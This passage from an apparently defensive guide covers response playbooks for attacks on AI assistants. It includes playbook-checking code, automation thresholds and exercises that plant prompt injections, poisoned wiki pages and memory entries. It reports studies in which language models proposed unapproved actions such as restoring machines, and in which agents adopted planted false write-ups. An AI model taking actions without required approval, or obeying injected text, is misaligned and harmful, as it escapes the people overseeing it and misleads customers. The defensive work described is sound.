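    return [step[key] for key in keys if key in step]

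def branches(step):
    found = [step[key] for key in ("on_true", "on_false") if key in step]
    return found + step.get("next_steps", []) + list(step.get("cases", {}).values())

starts = [book["workflow_start"]] + ([emergency] if emergency else [])
branch_of = {}
for start in starts:              # the list grows as the loop finds branches
    todo, done, ended = [start], set(), False
    while todo:
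        name = todo.pop()
        if name in done:
            continue
        done.add(name)
        if name not in steps:
            print("Missing step:", name)
        elif branch_of.setdefault(name, start) != start:
            print("Step shared by two branches:", name)
        else:
            ended = ended or steps[name]["type"] == "end"
            todo += following(steps[name])
            starts += [b for b in branches(steps[name]) if b not in starts]
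    if not ended:
        print("Branch without its own end step:", start)

for name in steps.keys() - branch_of.keys():
    print("Unreachable step:", name)

for name, step in steps.items():
    if step["type"] != "end" and not {"on_completion", "on_success"} & step.keys():
        print("No next step after:", name)
    if step["type"].endswith("action") and not (emergency or "on_failure" in step):
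        print("No path for failure:", name)
    known = set(book.get("playbook_variables", {})) | set(step.get("step_variables", {}))
    used = set(re.findall(r"(__[\w-]+?__):value", json.dumps(step)))
    used |= set(step.get("in_args", []) + step.get("out_args", []))
    for variable in sorted(used - known):
        print("Undefined variable:", variable, "in", name)
```

The program prints nothing for the complete triage playbook. If an editor deletes the definition of `__cause__`, the program lists the two steps that use that variable. It does not check whether a variable has a value by the time a step uses it.

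An undefined variable can make a playbook step fail without anyone noticing. SOARCA, an open-source program that runs CACAO playbooks, leaves such a variable unchanged in the command, according to its developer, the Dutch research organisation TNO. It also treats any web response with a code from 200 to 299 as a success. SOARCA could therefore record a request to hide the chunks of case `__case_id__:value` as successful even though nothing was hidden. The control that hides chunks should return an error if it finds no such case.

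The last check is a dry run, in which the team points every web command at a server that only records requests, runs each branch, and compares the recorded requests with the intended ones. Zych and colleagues first gave their test five deliberately broken commands to confirm that it would reject them, which is a good habit for any checking program. A dry run does not show whether the real control accepts the request, so the team also needs a trial on an isolated copy of the assistant. The team should repeat both tests after every update. Zych and colleagues cite a survey of 2,224 descriptions of web interfaces, in which 251 versions broke existing uses, mostly without first marking the old function as outdated.

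### CACAO Roaster and SOARCA

CACAO Roaster is an open-source editor for CACAO playbooks. SOARCA's developers have demonstrated a beta link that lets users write a playbook in Roaster and run it in SOARCA.

SOARCA has grown since its first release. SOARCA's *Executable playbooks*, which documents version 1.0, lists only start, end, action and if/else steps as supported. Release 1.1 added manual commands, PowerShell, execution reports and a link to the case management program The Hive, according to TNO's *SOARCA V1.1* (2025). The fuller documentation also describes loops, parallel branches and calls to other playbooks. Several differences from the specification would still affect the playbooks in the earlier sections:

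| Feature of those playbooks | Behaviour in SOARCA | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| `switch-condition` | The documentation lists no component for it | Use a chain of `if-condition` steps |
| People and teams as CACAO agents | SOARCA runs only steps whose CACAO agent has its own type, `soarca` | Use that type, and name the person in the command |
| Conditions with `==` | The documentation gives only `=` and `!=` | Write `=` |
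| A called playbook that defines `__case_id__` again | SOARCA does not pass on a variable that both files define | Define it only in the calling playbook, and ignore the checker's warning |
| `parallel` | The branches run one after another | Start urgent work as a separate playbook |
| Manual steps without a time limit | They fail after ten minutes | Set a `timeout` on every manual step |

The `parallel` difference could do harm in the playbook for a poisoned knowledge base. The clean-up branch comes first and may take up to three days, and customer support would not start correcting false answers until the clean-up had finished.

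TNO describes SOARCA as alpha software for research and demonstrations. By default it does not encrypt its connections and requires no login, so anyone who can reach it on the network can start a playbook. A team that wants to try it should turn on encryption and login, and use test credentials.

### Other platforms and actual adoption

Many teams already have a platform with its own playbook format, such as Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* recommends building playbooks for AI incidents before the AI system goes live. Its examples include revoking an AI agent's credentials, isolating a model's endpoint and retrieving the full history of prompts and responses. It does not mention CACAO, so a team has to rebuild each CACAO step in Sentinel by hand. Sentinel playbooks run on Azure Logic Apps, which can start a workflow on a web request.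 A team could therefore keep the order of steps and the decisions in CACAO and use an `http-api` command to start each Azure workflow.

MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, has playbooks in the form of Jupyter notebooks and scripts that convert them to and from CACAO. Converting a notebook to CACAO takes five to ten seconds and ends with a schema check. The script that converts CACAO to a notebook assumes that the playbook has no branches, so it suits a simple search but not the triage playbook. Knogin states that its commercial Argus platform imports CACAO 2.0 files, rejects invalid ones and can carry out their OpenC2 commands.

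Support for CACAO is broader than its known use. OASIS Open's *OASIS Unveils CACAO v2.0* (2023) lists Cisco, Cyware, IBM and NIST among the organisations behind the standard, but this does not show that they run CACAO playbooks. Tsirakis, Fysarakis and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge*, write that a lack of tools limits practical deployment, and they released an open-source library system to help. Zych and colleagues tested their registry with their own program and left a trial in SOARCA for later. A company that adopts CACAO today gets a clear, checkable record of its procedures, but its suppliers may not be able to run the files.

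### Which steps to automate

Two costs determine whether software should act before a person has looked. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *L* the extra loss during a real attack while the system waits for approval. Automatic action is cheaper on average if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which means *q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that the approver always decides correctly and that waiting for approval costs €50 per real attack. Answering one flagged prompt without tools or links costs about €1 if the alarm is false, so automating this step saves money once 2% of alerts are real. Wrongly suspending a customer costs €40, which raises the threshold to 44%. In the prompt injection example, 8% of single alerts and 78% of combined alerts were real. The system could therefore automatically withhold tools and links after any alert, but it should automatically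 suspend a customer only after a combined alert.

But once the search excludes a document, waiting to delete it does almost no harm, so *L* is close to zero and a person should always decide whether to delete it. This is a good reason to contain an attack with reversible controls first.

| Treatment | Steps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Answer without tools or links; block images; copy evidence; make memory read-only | Easy to reverse, and a mistake costs little |
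| Approved by a person | Suspend an account; revoke a shared credential; hide a whole wiki; take the assistant offline | Software can do it quickly, but a mistake affects many people or an innocent customer |
| Manual | Decide whether a page is genuine; delete originals; rewrite a memory entry; notify an authority | The step needs judgement, or nobody can undo it |

An attacker can trigger false alarms on purpose, which lowers *q*. The software should therefore limit its automatic actions, for instance to ten suspensions an hour, and call somebody when it reaches the limit.

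In CACAO, an approval requires a manual command that returns a variable such as `__approved__`, followed by an `if-condition` that checks it. The variable starts as "no", so a missing response counts as a refusal. The approver should see the exact command and identifiers, not a language model's summary of them. The approval should also cover a fixed list of chunks, because otherwise any chunks a colleague adds later would be deleted without review.

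These rules belong in software, because a model may not follow them reliably. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, gave two models the records of 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team and asked for response plans. The models could choose from five actions, of which isolating a computer and restoring one needed approval. The table gives the share of plans that included such an action without a record of approval:

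| Model | No policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made one model much worse and the other slightly better. A simple rule-based program then removed all 466 unapproved actions. Barbieri and colleagues report that this did not reduce the plans' overlap with what human analysts had done. It was unlikely to, because the program removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations, the same numbers that appeared only in the models' plans. The analysts had no violations, but the researchers inferred their approvals from a general mapping of tasks, without the approval logs.

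The result is therefore weak evidence that people follow policy better than models, and both models are now several generations old. It is stronger evidence that adding a rule to the prompt is not a dependable control. A response team should also have the program pause and ask for approval, an alternative Barbieri and colleagues tested, because the team may need an action that disappears from a plan.

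### Playbooks written by a language model

A language model can save a team much of the typing when converting old playbooks. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues collected 40 playbooks in the formats of three commercial products, 20 from Phantom and 10 each from Fortinet and Demisto, and used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to translate them into CACAO. They also translated ten of the playbooks by hand for comparison.

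| Method | Effect |
|---|---|
| All prompting techniques together | 73% fewer format errors on average, and 84% fewer with GPT-4o |
| Excerpts from the CACAO rules in the prompt | About 83% fewer errors with the OpenAI models |
| One prompt for the whole playbook instead of four smaller tasks | Three times as many errors |
| Up to five rounds of correction | Almost no format errors with the OpenAI models |

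The corrected files were still not ready to run. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues had changed the schema to ignore CACAO agents, targets and commands, which their method did not translate. Correction also made some of the content less accurate, and the match to the handmade metadata fell by up to about 20%. The models often confused variables for one step with variables for the whole playbook, and the extra prompting made this worse.

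GPT-4o's workflows differed from the handmade ones by 0.15 on a scale where 0 means identical. The scale divides the number of changes needed to make the two versions match by the total number of steps and links in both. For two workflows with ten steps and ten links each, 0.15 means six changes. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but even one could be a missing approval, so a person should still compare every branch with the original.

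Ordinary code may handle commands better than a language model. Zych and colleagues compared a pipeline built around Claude models with a fixed-rule program. The program did as well as the pipeline or better on every mechanical check, and it captured 99.8% of the required parameters, compared with 78.6% for the pipeline. The model's main contribution was to label 53% of the commands with a CACAO activity, which the fixed rules could not do. A team could use a model for names and labels, and code to copy addresses, parameters and identifiers.

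### When a response assistant reads the attacker's text

An injection in the evidence can also target a language model that helps with the response. An attacker might plant a sentence telling the model to classify the case as an ordinary error or to blame a harmless page. Like the classifier that scans prompts, this model should have no tools and return only fixed answers, here identifiers and a choice from a list. Separate software checks these against the log, and a person reviews them.

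Some planners hold back when they are unsure. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, have a model propose *N* actions and predict the recovery time *T* after each. They measure agreement as

λ = exp(−(β/*N*) × Σ(*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)²)

where *T̄* is the average prediction and β sets how strongly disagreement counts. With β = 0.1, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 hours give 0.94, and predictions of 4, 11 and 18 hours give 0.04. Below a chosen threshold, the system tests the action on a virtual copy of the network or asks an expert.

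Hammar and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold limits how often the system acts on a useless proposal if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker can break this assumption by planting a sentence that pushes every proposal in the same direction. The predictions may then agree closely enough for the planner to act on a bad plan.

Attackers can also plant false advice in the material that a security assistant looks up. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested this in *Poisoned Playbooks* on AI agents that try to exploit software flaws. Their "playbooks" are the kind of write-ups that security researchers post online, not response playbooks. The agent could search 8,651 write-ups, and the researchers added one with a false technical statement, which took 30 to 60 minutes to write. They counted the attack as successful if the agent's strategy depended on that statement.

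| Task | Cases | False statement adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Practice challenges with no competing source | 5 with Claude, 9 each with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro | All 23 |
| Well-documented real flaws, such as Log4Shell | 3 | None |
| Recent real flaws, with a false statement about how the software behaves when it runs | 7 | All 7 |
| A recent flaw in the database Redis | 1 | None with Claude Opus 4.6, although an earlier model had adopted it |

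Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can check. The agent rejected statements that the source code in front of it contradicted, sometimes rejected those that conflicted with its training, and accepted those that only a test of the running software could have disproved. The explanation is plausible, but they assigned the real flaws to these groups partly according to the outcome, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. They also tested only one agent design, and none of the tasks was incident response.

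The same weakness could still affect a responder. For example, a planted blog post might include the false claim that deleting a chunk from a certain vector index also clears every cached answer. An assistant that relied on this post would not clear the cache, and customers would keep getting the false warranty.

In the experiments, instructing the agent to separate what it could verify from what it could not reduced adoption from 100% to about zero in five challenges. Retrieving several sources also helped, but only if a correct one existed. Neither precaution supplies missing evidence, so Park and colleagues recommend human review when a plan depends on a single statement that the agent cannot check. In the cache example, an engineer can settle the question by deleting a test chunk on an isolated copy.

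### One exercise for each attack

A tabletop discussion is an easy first rehearsal, and teams often discover during it that nobody has the password for a control. After that, the team needs technical exercises with harmless test content. The exercises suggested below use an isolated copy of the kettle assistant, or an invented product that no real customer would ask about.

| Attack | Planted test content | Expected alert | Pass mark |
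|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A tester asks the assistant to add a made-up code word to its answers | Classifier flags the prompt | Team suspends the session within 15 minutes and leaves the account open |
| Indirect prompt injection | A test web page with hidden text that requests the code word and an image from a company server | Unexpected image in an answer | No request reaches the server after 15 minutes, and the team identifies the page |
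| Knowledge-base poisoning | Three differently worded pages with a false warranty for the invented kettle | Contradiction with the approved page | Team removes all three, and none returns after the nightly synchronisation |
| Memory poisoning | A false preference in a test account, with two later entries based on it | Memory entry saved after reading a web page | Team removes all three and keeps at least 19 of 20 genuine entries |
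| Model extraction | Ten linked accounts that send questions from one template | Link between the accounts | Team groups at least nine and contacts the provider within an hour |
| Knowledge-base extraction | Ten accounts that divide a test manual between them | High coverage for the group | Alert comes before they reach half of the manual, and no genuine dealer loses access |

The company should ask its model provider for permission before the model extraction exercise, since the provider may otherwise ban the company's account. The testers should also allow for failed injections. At a success rate of one in five, they need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96).

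If a language model helps with the response, one exercise should include a planted log entry containing an instruction to close the case. The exercise leader keeps a list of all planted content and a phrase that stops the exercise at once. The list prevents a false report to a regulator, and the team uses it afterwards to confirm that no test content remains.

### Measuring the response

Four measures cover both the speed of the response and its side effects:

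- time to detect = time of the alert − time of the first affected answer
- time to contain = time of the last affected answer − time of the alert
- share of affected answers found = affected answers on the team's list / all affected answers
- share of users wrongly blocked = innocent users blocked / all innocent users

Suppose 40 colleagues play ordinary customers and editors in the exercise on knowledge-base poisoning:

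| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The false warranty pages enter the index |
| 09:12 | First false answer |
| 10:02 | Alert |
| 10:31 | The team hides the pages |
| 10:47 | Last false answer, from the cache |

The team took 50 minutes to detect the attack and 45 to contain it. Containment would have measured 29 minutes if counted only until the team hid the pages, but that would have ignored the false answers still in the cache. The log contains 80 false answers. The team listed 74 answers, 72 of which were false, so it found 90% of the false answers. It suspended five accounts that had edited the same wiki folder. Four belonged to innocent colleagues, so it wrongly blocked 10% of all innocent colleagues. The next version of the playbook should clear the cache sooner and check who made each edit before suspending anyone.

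In a real incident, nobody knows how many answers were affected. The team can estimate what share of them it found by having a second analyst read a random sample of the answers not on the list.

A team may respond faster in an exercise because it learned from the previous one, so a single improvement does not prove that the playbook helps. A fairer test gives the playbook to only one of two similar teams, then swaps their roles for the next attack. If the playbook made no difference, the team using it would have only a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six of six such comparisons.

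Published evidence is much less direct. Tsirakis and colleagues summarise two studies, one of 1,217 playbooks that also used surveys and interviews, and another that found common frameworks too vague for less experienced technicians. Both concern how people write and adapt playbooks more than whether response improves. Barbieri and colleagues cite evidence that analysts often depart from the documented steps, so an exercise should record which steps people skipped and why. Hammar and colleagues report that their planner shortened recovery times by up to 30%, but they compared it with other language models. None of these studies tested playbooks for attacks on RAG systems, so a company's own exercises are likely to be its best evidence.

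### Sharing a playbook

Another operator may face the same attack, but a response playbook also describes its owner's defences. Before sharing one, the company should make a separate edition with its own `id` and remove:

- names, telephone numbers and email addresses of staff, customers and suppliers
- passwords, tokens and the names of entries in the key store
- internal addresses, including those in web commands
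- decoy records and the exact limits that trigger an alert
- details of past cases in descriptions and default values

A text search misses anything inside base64-encoded commands, so the team has to decode them first. The team should sign the file only after the last change. A valid signature does not mean that the steps are safe or correct.

The `markings` property can carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of sharing rules:

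| Label | Who may receive the playbook | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the named recipients | A playbook for an attack still in progress |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | Instructions for a supplier's own staff |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need it | A repair for a shared service |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community | A tested playbook without private details |
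| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A general outline |

The label does not technically prevent anyone from passing the file on, so secrets have no place in it even under TLP:RED.

STIX can carry information about a threat together with the response to it, but its standard "course of action" object holds only a text description. *Cybersecurity Playbook Sharing with STIX 2.1* (Mavroeidis and Zych, 2022) presents an extension that puts a whole playbook inside the object, in CACAO or another format, along with its creator and dates. The sender can link the playbook to the attack it mitigates, but the recipient's software has to support the extension. MISP has its own playbook object, which follows the same distribution settings as other MISP data.

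Tsirakis and colleagues list unclear versions and outdated content among the main obstacles to using shared playbooks. A short note on how far the sender has tested the file would also help. The registry of Zych and colleagues rates its commands on six levels: generated, checked for structure, tested by sending requests, tested to a limited extent on live or simulated systems, reviewed, and under operational control. Most are at the third level, and none has reached the fifth.

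The recipient should verify the signature, check that the creator has not revoked the playbook, and read every command before connecting the playbook to a real system. The recipient then replaces the addresses and CACAO agents with its own and repeats the checks, the dry run and at least one exercise.
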